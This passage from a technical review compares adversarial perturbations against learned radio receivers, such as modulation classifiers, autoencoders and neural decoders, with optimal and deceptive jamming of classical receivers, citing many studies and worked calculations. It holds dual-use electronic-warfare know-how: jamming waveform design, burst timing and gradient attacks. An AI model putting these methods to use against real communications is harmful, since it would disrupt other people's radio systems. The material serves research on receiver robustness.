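| −1 | −1.2 | −2.2 | −1 | −1 |

The ordinary receiver is now wrong half the time, which is no better than guessing. It fails because its rule suits ordinary noise rather than this jamming. The four received values are all different, so the jammer hasn't destroyed any information, and a receiver with the right rule would make no errors. Gaussian noise of the same power would cause errors only about 20 per cent of the time, but no change of rule could remove them.

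Real channels add noise, which makes the aware receiver's task harder, but the principle still holds. Amuru and Buehrer find that deciding by sign is no longer the most accurate rule when their optimal jammer is present. They assume the victim keeps using it because most radios don't check for jamming.

One general result is that the best jamming signal needs no more than two power levels along each axis of the I/Q plane. Its modulation doesn't always match the victim's, since BPSK is best against BPSK but QPSK is best against 16-QAM. *On Jamming Against Wireless Networks* (2015) reports that BPSK and QPSK jammers also beat Gaussian noise when several jammers attack a network and there is no fading, because they change the distances between constellation points more effectively.

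When the victim's signal is strong, the jammer should concentrate its power in bursts, because a weak continuous signal would rarely push a symbol across a boundary, whereas a strong burst ruins a few symbols. In one of Amuru and Buehrer's examples, the jamming is 10 dB above the background noise and the victim uses 16-QAM. If the victim's signal is 16 dB above the noise, the jammer should transmit continuously. At 22 dB it should transmit 23 per cent of the time, and at 28 dB only one-sixteenth of the time, with sixteen times the power.

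The most effective jamming signal also depends on the receiver's structure. Many modern systems, including Wi-Fi, spread their data across many narrow subcarriers, which the receiver separates with a Fourier transform. The transform turns an ordinary QPSK jamming signal into something like Gaussian noise, so the signal loses its advantage. If the jammer puts its symbols on matching subcarriers, they survive the transform and cause significantly more errors.

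These results assume that the jammer knows the victim's modulation and the strength of both signals at the victim's receiver. The ideal case also assumes that the jamming signal arrives in phase and on time. A BPSK jamming signal that arrives 90 degrees out of phase has almost no effect, because the receiver measures only the other axis. Amuru and Buehrer put the typical loss from random phase offsets at 1 to 2 dB. Random timing errors reduce the jammer's advantage further, making the signal about as effective as Gaussian noise.

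A jammer can try to learn by trial and error which signals work best. In *Jamming Bandits*, Amuru, Tekin and colleagues (2014) let a jammer choose its modulation, power and pulse length this way. They treated the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. *Linear Jamming Bandits* (2022) notes that, with this approach, the best signal can look like a failure when its phase is wrong. In both studies, the jammer uses machine learning against a classical receiver.

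### Imitating a valid message

Amuru and Buehrer measured symbol errors and left error-correcting codes for future work. A code permits only certain sequences of symbols, called codewords, so a receiver can correct a damaged sequence by finding the codeword most likely to have produced it. Codes protect well against random errors, but a jammer that knows the code can also send codewords.

The jammer described earlier sends +1 or −1 with the same power as the signal. If it chooses at random, half of the received values are zero and contain no information about the transmitted symbol. The rest are reliable, so a good code could still carry about half a bit per symbol. If the jammer instead sends a codeword from the same code, the receiver gets the sum of two valid codewords and can't tell which one came from the transmitter. Extra redundancy doesn't help, because the jammer's codeword has the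 same redundancy.

Information theorists study this situation with a model known as an arbitrarily varying channel. Let W(y|x,s) be the probability that the receiver gets y when the transmitter sends x and the jammer puts the channel in state s. *Detecting Symmetrizability in Physical Systems* (2025) gives the condition under which imitation succeeds completely. The jammer needs a strategy U, where U(s|x̂) is the probability that it uses state s when it imitates the symbol x̂, such that for every x, x̂ and y

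Σₛ W(y|x,s) U(s|x̂) = Σₛ W(y|x̂,s) U(s|x).

The left side describes a transmitter that sends x while the jammer imitates x̂, and the right side describes the reverse. If the two sides are always equal, the receiver can't tell the cases apart, and the channel is "symmetrizable". *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise* (2019) describes the jammer's codeword as an "impostor" and states that a symmetrizable channel has a capacity of zero if nothing limits the jammer's choice of states. No fixed code can then carry messages over it reliably at any positive rate.

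A limit on the jammer's power can keep the channel usable. If imitating the transmitter takes more power than the jammer has, the jammer can still cause errors, but it can't make its imitation indistinguishable from the real transmission. The transmitter and receiver can also secretly agree on a randomly chosen code, so the jammer doesn't know which codewords to imitate. Encrypted military navigation codes similarly protect against fabricated signals, but not against an attacker who records real signals and rebroadcasts them.

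The theory sets a limit on what any receiver can do. The jammer with a strength of 1.2 defeated one decision rule, but a better rule would have recovered every symbol. An impostor that sends a complete, equally plausible codeword defeats every rule, because nothing in the received signal shows which codeword is genuine.

### Rules that engineers can inspect

Engineers designed the rules that these attacks exploit, and they can explain why they chose each one. A range gate follows the balance of energy because a target's echo is normally the strongest signal nearby. A BPSK receiver decides each bit by the signal's sign because that is the most accurate method in Gaussian noise. Both rules work well when the only disturbances to genuine signals are random, but an attacker's disturbance isn't random.

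Because the receiver's rule is explicit, engineers can often work out an attack on paper and design a specific fix. Masters' catalogue of countermeasures includes leading-edge tracking, in which a radar follows the front of an echo, where a delayed copy has less influence. It also includes limiting the acceleration that a tracker will accept, so that the tracker rejects gate movements too abrupt for an aircraft. *Mitigation of Radar Range Deception Jamming Using Random Finite Sets* (2024) proposes a tracker that estimates the false displacement and corrects for it.

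However, understanding a weakness doesn't always make it easy to fix. Calatrava and colleagues warn that changing the waveform from pulse to pulse can reduce the coherence that a radar's sensitivity depends on. Some coding methods preserve coherence, but a fixed pattern may become predictable enough for an advanced jammer to exploit.

The attacker may not be able to inspect the receiver's rule. Calatrava and colleagues describe white-box and black-box versions of pull-off, and consider the black-box version more realistic. In that version, the jammer adjusts its strategy according to how often the deception succeeds. Jammers of conventional radar therefore also face the problem of attacking an unknown receiver, even though the receiver's own engineers could look up its rule.

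Some newer defences lose part of that advantage. A traditional test for deception compares a statistic with a threshold, and its designers need to know how genuine and false signals behave. Neural networks can classify the type of jamming without a hand-set threshold, but Calatrava and colleagues warn that these networks tend to overfit to the simulated environment they were trained in.

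## Does an adversarial perturbation need less power than jamming?

A neural network's rule is harder for an attacker to read than a range gate's, but an attacker who has the network's parameters can calculate which small change to the input will do the most harm. Much of the research on attacking learned radios does this with the fast gradient method, and generally finds that the resulting signals need far less power than jamming. That finding holds as long as "jamming" means random noise.

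### From the loss function to a signal

Let L(x, y) be a model's loss, or measure of error, on a block of samples x whose true class is y. The gradient g has one entry for each number in x, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ,

where g·δ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the attacker can spend a total energy E, this sum is largest when δ points in the same direction as g:

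δ = √E × g / ‖g‖.

The loss rises by about √E × ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose the gradient for a single pair of I and Q values is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. With an energy of 0.01, the perturbation that raises the loss most is (0.06, 0.08), and it raises the loss by 0.06 × 3 + 0.08 × 4 = 0.5. A random perturbation of the same energy is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. The same perturbation left the bits of the earlier QPSK symbol unchanged, but the fast gradient method pushes all of a classifier's hundreds of inputs in the harmful direction at once.

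Some researchers limit how much each number can change instead of limiting the total energy. The best perturbation is then δ = ε × sign(g), which moves every number up or down by the same amount ε. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer moves against the gradient of the loss for that answer.

Taking a single gradient step is fast but imprecise, because the gradient changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient each time, and scales the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the limit.

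### Measuring a perturbation's power

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, proposed two measures. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the perturbation's power divided by the signal's power, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is the perturbation's power divided by the noise power. In decibels,

PNR = PSR + signal-to-noise ratio.

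The nudge in the QPSK example had a PSR of −20 dB and a PNR of −10 dB.

The standard of imperceptibility mentioned earlier, a PNR of no more than 0 dB, comes from Sadeghi and Larsson. Whether a perturbation meets it depends heavily on the signal-to-noise ratio. A perturbation 10 dB below the signal is level with the noise when that ratio is 10 dB, but 8 dB above the noise when the ratio is 18 dB. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) instead treat a perturbation as hidden if it is more than 10 dB below the signal, because a published detector can find interference at that level. The same perturbation could therefore count as hidden under one limit but not the other.

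### The early experiments

Sadeghi and Larsson attacked VT-CNN2, a small convolutional network, on the same public dataset of 11 modulation types that Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues used. For each signal, they calculated the gradient direction towards every wrong class, found the shortest step in each direction that changed the network's classification, and used the smallest of these steps as the perturbation. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network and the signal, every classification was wrong once the perturbation was about as strong as the noise. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still reduced accuracy considerably.

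An attacker rarely knows the exact signal in advance, so Sadeghi and Larsson also computed a universal perturbation, a single signal meant to work on any input. They calculated the gradients for a random sample of signals and used the direction that accounted for the most variation among them. Computing the perturbation from 50 signals took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for an existing method. At 10 dB below the signal, the universal perturbation cut the network's accuracy by half.

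The universal perturbation did almost as well when it was computed on a substitute network with a different architecture and shifted by a random number of samples. The shifts were circular, so samples pushed off one end of the block reappeared at the other. A jammer that continuously repeats a block-length perturbation would produce the same effect, whatever the delay. The attacker in this test still had the target's training data.

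Sadeghi and Larsson compared the universal perturbation with Gaussian noise of the same power, which they call a classical jamming attack. The perturbation did much more damage. They concluded that an attacker needs significantly less power than in conventional jamming, which they define as transmitting only random noise.

Flowers and colleagues measured the saving a year later. They trained a similar network on the same dataset and applied the sign version of the fast gradient method directly to the classifier's input, with no radio channel in between. The perturbation did more harm than Gaussian noise even at 30 dB below the signal. At 10 dB below, accuracy fell below the roughly 9 per cent expected from random guessing among 11 classes. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, or about six times as much, to do the same damage.

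They also trained three copies of a network on blocks of 128, 256 and 512 samples, and found that larger inputs made the classifier easier to attack. The network with the largest input was the most accurate on clean signals, but not once the perturbation was less than about 55 dB below the signal. At less than 15 dB below, the ranking was completely reversed, with the smallest input giving the highest accuracy. A longer block contains more evidence about the modulation, but it also lets in more of the attacker's energy.

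### Newer classifiers

VT-CNN2 dates from 2016, but later designs haven't overcome its weaknesses so far, although adversarial training, which uses perturbed signals, helps. In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) tested two transformers, a newer kind of network that weighs the relations between different parts of its input. Both had undergone adversarial training and were attacked using projected gradient descent.

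| Perturbation relative to the noise | Large transformer | Compact transformer |
|---|---|---|
| −30 dB | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| −20 dB | 82.2% | 74.5% |
| −10 dB | 63.1% | 50.8% |

Even with a defence designed for this attack, the large transformer's accuracy fell by 23 percentage points as the perturbation's power rose from a thousandth to a tenth of the noise power.

*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested a ResNet, a deeper convolutional network, on 24 modulations at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. A second network, trained to restore clean signals, processed the input first. With one fixed setting, the pair classified 70 per cent of unperturbed signals correctly. Accuracy fell to 37 per cent under the strongest projected gradient attack and to 23 per cent under a variant that accumulates gradients from step to step.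 The defence still beat adversarial training in every comparison, and it took 1.2 hours of processor time to train, compared with 14.7 for adversarial training.

We can't tell from these results how much power an attacker saves, because Liu and colleagues limit the change to each number without giving a power ratio, and neither their results nor the transformer study's accuracy figures include a comparison with noise of equal power. Not every network does badly under attack. In *Jamming Identification with Differential Transformer for Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2025), a transformer that recognises types of jamming stayed about 95 per cent accurate under a small perturbation, but only when the jamming was strong and easy to recognise. The attacks have changed less than the networks. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) still includes the fast gradient method and Sadeghi and Larsson's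 universal perturbation among its tests.

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler compare attacks with noise of equal power and vary what the attacker knows. One of their targets was a recurrent network that distinguishes Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals with about 91 per cent accuracy when it isn't under attack. They used the fast gradient method to attack it at 12 dB below the signal, with substitute models that resembled the target to different degrees.

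| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the trained parameters | 12.8% |
| The full design, but not the trained parameters | 19.7% |
| The number and type of layers, but not their sizes | 34.8% |
| The type of network only | 35.6% |
| Nothing about the network | 48.4% |

Random guessing among three classes would be right a third of the time, and only the two best-informed attackers pushed the classifier's accuracy below that. On the standard modulation dataset, all of the less informed attacks still did more damage than noise of equal power. Adversarial perturbations therefore do save power, but part of the saving depends on information that an enemy may not have.

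### Why noise is a weak baseline

Random noise is one of the least effective signals a jammer can send if it knows the receiver's rule. This is easy to calculate for a correlator, which needs no training. Suppose the correlator takes 256 received numbers, multiplies each by the matching entry in a known pattern of +1s and −1s, and adds up the results.

Interference that follows the pattern with an amplitude of 0.01 contributes 0.01 at every position, so it shifts the total by 2.56. White noise with a typical size of 0.01 partly cancels itself and shifts the total by only about 0.01 × √256 = 0.16. To produce the same typical shift, the noise would need 16 times the amplitude, and so 256 times the energy, a difference of 24 dB.

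This is processing gain from the attacker's side. The gradient of the correlator's output is the pattern itself, so the fast gradient method would produce a copy of the pattern, much as DRFM does by recording it. A saving of 24 dB isn't evidence of a new kind of weakness in correlators, so the 8 dB that Flowers and colleagues measured can't be evidence of one in neural networks.

A saving larger than the correlator's 24 dB doesn't settle the matter either. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition*, found that Gaussian noise needed 28 dB more power than the fast gradient method to cause a similar drop in accuracy. Their figure compares error rates, while the correlator's compares typical shifts. If the typical shift from noise is just large enough to change the correlator's decision, noise changes it only about 16 per cent of the time,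 because half of the shifts go the harmless way and many others are too small. To change the decision a quarter of the time, noise needs about 27.5 dB more energy than aligned interference. A saving of 28 dB is therefore roughly what we'd expect from a simple rule that adds up 256 numbers.

The advantage also depends on alignment, as it did for Amuru and Buehrer's optimal jamming signals. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler computed perturbations for particular blocks of 128 samples from the modulation dataset, then delayed them. After a delay of more than ten samples, their weak perturbation did about as much damage as noise. Stronger perturbations were less affected by delay, and Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation avoided most of the problem.

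### A stricter test

A better question is whether a model fails at a smaller perturbation than the real difference between the signals requires. A likelihood-based classifier can serve as the baseline. For each candidate modulation, it averages exp(−|r − s|²/2σ²) over the constellation points s for each received symbol r, where σ² is the noise power along each axis. It then multiplies the averages for all the symbols together and picks the modulation with the highest product.

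When the noise is weak, the classifier chooses the constellation whose nearest points have the smallest average squared distance from the received symbols. To change the classification, an attacker has to move the symbols halfway to the nearest points of another constellation. If D² is the average squared distance between the symbols and those points, the weakest perturbation that succeeds has a power of D²/4.

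This gives the following limits for constellations with an average power of 1 and a classifier that knows the signal's amplitude, phase and timing. PAM4 modulation uses four amplitudes along one axis.

| Change | D² | Perturbation relative to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| One BPSK symbol to the opposite symbol | 4 | 0 dB |
| QPSK to BPSK | 0.586 | −8.3 dB |
| BPSK to PAM4, or QPSK to 16-QAM | 0.117 | −15.3 dB |
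| 16-QAM to 64-QAM | 0.039 | −20.1 dB |

Reversing a BPSK symbol takes as much power as the symbol itself, but making a receiver mistake one modulation for another can take a hundredth of that power, even if the receiver uses the best possible classification rule. The formula for these power limits doesn't cover pairs such as QPSK and 8-PSK, where the larger constellation can contain every point of the smaller one. Stronger noise also changes the limits, and an attacker who knows the noise exactly may be able to exploit it.

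Some apparent failures of learned classifiers are therefore caused by the test. In *SafeAMC*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) trained a network on perturbations 20 dB below the signal and found that it could no longer tell 16-QAM from 64-QAM. They suspected that a perturbation of this strength actually turns one into the other, and the calculated limit of −20.1 dB supports this. They recommend setting the strength separately for each modulation, which few researchers do.

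Flowers and colleagues examined individual signals, with mixed results. Their BPSK example failed when the perturbation was about 15 dB below the signal, close to the limit for PAM4. Their 16-QAM example failed at about 30 dB below the signal, a tenth of the power in the table.

In *On the benefits of robust models*, Maroto and colleagues compared three classifiers on a task with only BPSK, QPSK, 16-QAM and 64-QAM: a version of VT-CNN2, a ResNet, and a simple trained rule applied to higher-order cumulants. They attacked each classifier with a perturbation computed with full knowledge of it.

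| Classifier | No attack | 25 dB below signal | 20 dB below | 15 dB below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 version | 100% | 50.0% | 48.5% | 25.9% |
| ResNet | 100% | 39.3% | 27.9% | 15.2% |
| Cumulants | 97.7% | 27.8% | 25.0% | 0% |

An attack that fooled a classifier only on 16-QAM and 64-QAM would reduce accuracy to 50 per cent, and one that also fooled it on QPSK would reduce accuracy to 25 per cent. The VT-CNN2 figures are close to this pattern, with the second drop near the calculated limit of −15.3 dB. This is only a plausible reading, because the accuracies don't show which signals the classifier got wrong. The ResNet did worse than expected from these distances, and the cumulant classifier did worse still.

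The cumulant result is evidence against blaming neural networks in particular, because people chose those features from signal theory and training determined only the final decision rule. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) also found that older machine-learning methods, from decision trees to support vector machines, offered no protection against small crafted perturbations. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*, suggest that an eavesdropper who detects an attack could switch to a classifier based on higher-order statistics, but an attacker who expected the switch could prepare for it.

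The direction of the perturbation is the clearest sign that the weakness is learned. To make a likelihood-based classifier mistake QPSK for BPSK, an attacker must push each symbol towards one of the two BPSK points. Maroto and colleagues computed a perturbation, 20 dB below the signal, to cause the same error in the VT-CNN2 version. When they plotted the result on the I/Q plane, most symbols hadn't moved towards either BPSK point. They concluded that the network relied on accidental correlations in its training data instead of the statistics that distinguish the modulations.

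In *SafeAMC*, Maroto and colleagues report that this perturbation fooled the normally trained network. By calculation, fooling a likelihood-based classifier would have required −8.3 dB, about fifteen times the power that fooled the network. After adversarial training, the perturbation moved the symbols further towards the BPSK points, but the network still classified the signal correctly. The result comes from a single test signal in simple noise, but it meets the stricter test, which no comparison with Gaussian noise could do.

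Adversarial training helps a classifier resist perturbations, but with a large loss of accuracy on unperturbed signals. In the same study, a ResNet for 24 modulations was right 60.8 per cent of the time on unperturbed signals and 17.7 per cent under a perturbation 20 dB below the signal. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the perturbation to 32.5 per cent but cut accuracy on unperturbed signals to 36.1 per cent.

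Replacing the network with a likelihood-based classifier isn't practical, because small errors in its assumptions about the channel badly reduce its accuracy. *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2022) instead used one to help train a network. The researchers generated the signals, so they knew the channel and could calculate the true probability of each modulation. An attack 20 dB below the signal reduced the accuracy of a ResNet trained on ordinary labels from 86 to 20 per cent, while one trained on the calculated probabilities fell to 27 per cent. Adding the calculated probabilities to adversarial training raised accuracy from 55 to 59 per cent under attack and from 57 to 67 per cent on clean signals.

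### Structured jamming as the baseline

A commander choosing between an adversarial perturbation and jamming would want to compare the perturbation with the best jamming available. But Sadeghi and Larsson, Flowers and colleagues, and Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler all compare it with Gaussian noise. Studies that test a modulation classifier against structured or deceptive jamming of equal power seem very rare.

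The closest study is *Adversarial Jamming for a More Effective Constellation Attack* (Xie, Ji and colleagues, 2022), but its target was a demodulator, which recovers the bits of a signal whose modulation it already knows. They trained a model to demodulate 16-QAM and used adversarial methods to find the weakest signal that would cause errors. They compared this signal with Gaussian noise and with two partly structured signals, one with the amplitudes of Gaussian noise and phases chosen from the constellation, and the other with a fixed amplitude and random phases. The adversarial signal caused the most errors.

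An engineer could also have worked out this perturbation by hand, because in most cases it was the displacement from one constellation point to its nearest neighbour. When the average power was too low for this, Xie and colleagues transmitted at the necessary strength for only part of the time, as Amuru and Buehrer's optimal jammer had done seven years earlier. In this task, the adversarial method reproduced effective jamming. However, a demodulator that decides one symbol at a time has only two input values, so it offers few of the non-obvious directions for a perturbation that a classifier with hundreds of inputs may have.

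A simple deceptive jammer would be a fair baseline for attacks on a modulation classifier. If the jammer adds a synchronised BPSK signal of half the amplitude to a BPSK transmission, the sum has four evenly spaced levels and is a genuine PAM4 signal. The jammer needs a quarter of the transmission's power, or 6 dB less. The combined signal should deceive any classifier that can recognise PAM4, whether trained or hand-designed, and the attacker needs to know only the waveform. An adversarial perturbation that caused the same error at 20 dB below the signal would need 14 dB less power than the jammer, but the attacker would have to learn something about the model to design it.

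## Does a signal that fools a learned classifier also fool a classical receiver?

A direct way to test whether a weakness comes from learning is to give the same perturbed signal to a learned receiver and a classical one. Researchers have made several such comparisons, and the learned receiver usually does worse. But in nearly all of them, the attacker designed the perturbation for the learned receiver and then tried it on the classical one.

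### A classifier and a demodulator

*Targeted adversarial examples against RF deep classifiers* (Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and Morman, 2019) describes an attack on real radio recordings that fooled a neural network but not a classical demodulator. The network was trained to distinguish Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and ZigBee, a standard for low-power devices, in the 2.4 GHz band. The attack used the Carlini-Wagner algorithm, which searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a particular wrong answer, such as classifying Wi-Fi as Bluetooth. At limited strength, the attack caused a similar percentage of errors in a second network, which was trained to distinguish BPSK, QPSK and 8-PSK in synthetic signals.

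We'd expect this result even if adversarial perturbations exploited nothing peculiar to learned receivers, because a demodulator already knows the modulation and so has an easier job than a classifier. Suppose an attacker wants a QPSK signal to pass for BPSK, and moves a symbol from (0.71, 0.71) towards the BPSK point at (1, 0), stopping just past halfway, near (0.85, 0.35). Doing this to every symbol takes a perturbation about 8 dB below the signal, and in weak noise it fools even a classical, likelihood-based classifier. A QPSK demodulator still recovers both bits, because the point hasn't left the upper-right quarter of the plane.

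Researchers also design some attacks to fool the classifier without disrupting the classical receiver. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) defines an imperceptible perturbation as one that a receiver can filter out, so that the bit error rate stays close to normal. The intended use is self-protection, so a perturbation that defeated the friendly demodulator would be a failure.

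A simple classical measurement can sometimes reveal the attack. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller compared the peak-to-average power ratios of clean and perturbed signals. A statistical test on 50 signals of each kind was enough to detect a difference for BPSK, QPSK and 8-PSK, but 16-QAM required 200. The 50-signal test wasn't very reliable, since it also showed a difference between two sets of clean BPSK signals.

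### Two ways to send four bits

*Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2019) makes a fairer comparison, between two systems that do the same job. In an autoencoder system, a transmitter network and a receiver network are trained together and learn their own signals instead of using a standard modulation. The paper's autoencoder sent four bits in seven channel uses. The conventional system used BPSK and a Hamming code, which adds three check bits to every four message bits, and its decoder picked the most likely codeword. Without an attack, the two systems had roughly the same block error rate, the share of blocks that the receiver decodes wrongly.

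The attacker didn't know the target network's design or parameters, and computed the perturbation on a different autoencoder. The perturbation was universal, meant to work at any delay, and 6 dB weaker than the transmission. It caused more errors in the autoencoder system than Gaussian noise of the same power did. In the conventional system, the two caused about the same number of errors. The conventional system was also more robust to plain noise than the autoencoder was.

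The perturbation wasn't designed for the Hamming code, though, and a short calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose the BPSK signal is 6 dB above the background noise and the jammer is 6 dB below the signal. Then the conventional decoder's approximate block error rate depends on how well the jammer's signal suits it:

| Jamming signal, all at the same power | Blocks decoded wrongly |
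|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on both the I and Q axes | 0.2% |
| Gaussian noise on the I axis only, the one that BPSK uses | 2% |
| A push towards the nearest wrong codeword | 13% |

The last attacker does about 60 times as much damage as ordinary noise, so a conventional decoder can also be far more sensitive to a well-aimed signal than to noise. But this attacker has to know the transmitted codeword and match its timing and phase, while Sadeghi and Larsson's attacker knew much less. The calculation therefore doesn't show that the two systems are equally fragile.

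Many later studies have attacked autoencoder systems, mostly in simplified conditions. *Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares itself with 17 earlier studies. All 17 have a single attacker, and only four model the channel between the attacker and the receiver.

### Four decoders for the same code

*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of a learned weakness. It tests two learned decoders, the transformers ECCT and CrossMPT, and two classical ones, min-sum and sum-product. The classical decoders use belief propagation, which repeatedly exchanges estimates between the received bits and the code's parity checks until the two agree.

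All four decoders were tested on perturbations designed for ECCT, including a universal one and one tailored to each block by projected gradient descent. The table shows the average number of blocks per decoding failure, so higher is better. The code encodes 60 message bits as 121 transmitted bits, and the results are for the strongest signal tested.

| Decoder | No attack | Random noise | Universal perturbation | Tailored perturbation |
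|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT (learned) | 11,000 | 3,600 | 800 | 17 |
| CrossMPT (learned) | 17,000 | 3,800 | 880 | 55 |
| Min-sum (classical) | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Sum-product (classical) | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

The tailored perturbation made CrossMPT fail about 300 times as often, even though the attacker had designed it for another model. It made sum-product fail only 1.5 times as often. Without an attack, sum-product was nearly as accurate as CrossMPT.

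The absolute figures may be unreliable. Lei and colleagues describe the perturbation as having a thousandth of the signal's energy, but their formula would allow only a millionth. Random noise should make little difference at either strength, yet it tripled ECCT's failure rate.

A larger problem is that nobody designed an attack for the classical decoders. A perturbation can fail to transfer simply because the second receiver processes the signal differently. In *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries* (2020), perturbations designed for a network that takes I and Q samples did much less harm to a network trained on frequency features, although both were learned classifiers. ECCT and CrossMPT, by contrast, had the same training set-up and form of input, which may be why the attack transferred so well between them.

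### Neural receivers for 5G

In a 5G neural receiver, a network estimates the channel, corrects its distortion and calculates how likely each bit is to be a 1. A classical decoder then uses these probabilities to recover the message. Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, attacked two such receivers, NeuralReceiver and a reduced version of DeepRx. Against both, a standard projected gradient attack on the whole system was barely more effective than Gaussian noise.

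The attack failed because the gradient it follows almost vanished inside the classical decoder, so its failure doesn't show that the receiver is robust. The decoder works in repeated steps, and once its estimate of a bit is nearly certain, a tiny change at its input has almost no effect on its output. The gradient therefore shrinks at each step. For NeuralReceiver, it fell from about 10⁻³ at the first step to about 10⁻⁷ at the fifth.

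Saini and colleagues then designed perturbations to corrupt the confidence values before they reached the decoder. Under channel conditions the attacker hadn't seen, a perturbation 10 dB below the signal made NeuralReceiver lose half its blocks. Gaussian noise needed 8.5 dB more power to do the same, which put it only 1.5 dB below the signal. When the attacker knew the exact channel conditions, nearly every block failed even with the perturbation 12 dB below the signal.

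This result also weakens the case for classical receivers, because it shows that a poorly designed attack can make a fragile system look safe. Even if a perturbation designed for a learned decoder barely affects sum-product, we don't know what a well-designed attack on sum-product would do.

Saini and colleagues didn't test a classical receiver, and the weakness they found may not come entirely from learning. The most transferable perturbations concentrated on the parts of the signal that carry pilots, the reference symbols from which a receiver estimates the channel. Classical receivers also rely on pilots. Saini and colleagues note that this fits the results of *PyJama* (Ulbricht, Marti and colleagues, 2024), which used gradient descent to distribute a jammer's power against classical multi-antenna receivers. In both cases, an optimiser may have found a weak point in the signal format.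 Saini and colleagues also added their perturbations directly at the receiving antennas, with perfect synchronisation, and present the result as a weakness of the receiver model rather than a practical attack.

Under ordinary jamming, a learned receiver can do better than a conventional one. *Brownian Bridge Diffusion-Assisted Joint Channel Estimation and Data Detection* (2026) tests a learned receiver based on a diffusion model, a network that gradually recovers data from a corrupted version. All the receivers first passed the signal through the same jamming suppressor. The learned receiver consistently had the lowest bit error rate, while the conventional one kept making errors even when the jamming was relatively weak. But the jamming consisted of standard waveforms, such as frequency sweeps, that weren't designed to exploit the network. A learned receiver could therefore resist familiar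 jamming better because of its training and still be vulnerable to a signal designed to exploit it.

### Attacking features that people chose

When each modulation classifier faced an attack designed for it, the one based on cumulants did worse than both neural networks. Maroto and colleagues attribute this to the way cumulants are built from averages of products of samples. These averages suit white noise, because its values are unrelated to one another. An adversarial perturbation depends on both the signal and the classifier, so its effects on the averages can add up instead of cancelling. Like the rule that a range gate follows, cumulants were a sensible choice for random noise but a poor one against an intelligent opponent.

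A purely classical version of this classifier would replace the trained decision rule with thresholds that an engineer calculated. An attacker could still push the cumulants across those thresholds, and could use a textbook to work out how.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* shows that perturbations computed on a neural network also fooled older machine-learning methods. But these methods had all learned from the same collection of signals, and the result doesn't show that the perturbations would fool a classical receiver, which doesn't learn from data.

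### Why networks make these mistakes

One explanation is that networks rely on fragile features, which are patterns that help predict the right answer in the training data but that an attacker can reverse with a very small change. The perturbations that moved QPSK symbols in apparently irrelevant directions are evidence for this.

In *SafeAMC*, Maroto and colleagues also computed the reverse, a perturbation meant to make a genuine BPSK signal look even more like BPSK to the network. It raised a normally trained network's confidence but moved the symbols in seemingly random directions. A sensible perturbation would have cancelled some of the noise and moved the symbols closer to the two BPSK points.

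After adversarial training, the perturbation reduced the scatter along the Q axis but not along the I axis, although reducing both would have made the signal cleaner. Maroto and colleagues suspect that the mix of modulations in the training data caused this. Only BPSK and PAM4 had almost no Q component, so a small Q component was especially useful for identifying them. If this explanation is right, the network's sensitivity depends partly on which other modulations were in the training data.

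Lei and colleagues similarly suggest that learned decoders gain accuracy from "brittle, distribution-specific features", which would explain why the attack transferred so well from ECCT to CrossMPT. But cumulants are fragile too, so fragile features can't be the whole difference between learned and classical receivers. An engineer can at least list the cumulants a classifier uses and calculate how an attacker might change them, whereas nobody has a similar list for a neural network.

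Another possible explanation is high input dimension. Flowers and colleagues found that larger inputs made classifiers easier to attack, but a correlator also adds up small changes across many inputs. Sadeghi and Larsson note that effective attacks are generally harder to find when inputs are small, yet their receiver network, which had only 14 input values, still failed under attack. The perturbation in that test was much stronger than those that fool typical modulation classifiers, which suggests that dimension affects how much power an attacker needs more than whether an attack exists.

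The decoder results don't show a clear effect of dimension either. The tailored attack multiplied ECCT's failure rate by about 600 on a 49-bit code and by about 650 on the 121-bit code. Attacking CrossMPT directly multiplied its failure rate by about 1,900 on the shorter code and about 570 on the longer one. These codes differ in more than length, so the comparison doesn't isolate dimension. But sum-product also takes in 121 received values, so dimension alone can't explain why it resisted the transferred attack.

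A third explanation is that training pushes a network towards the right answers on its examples but leaves its decision boundaries largely unconstrained elsewhere. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* attributes the vulnerability to the assumption that signals in use will follow the same distribution as those in training. A likelihood-based classifier, by contrast, has a formula that covers every possible input.

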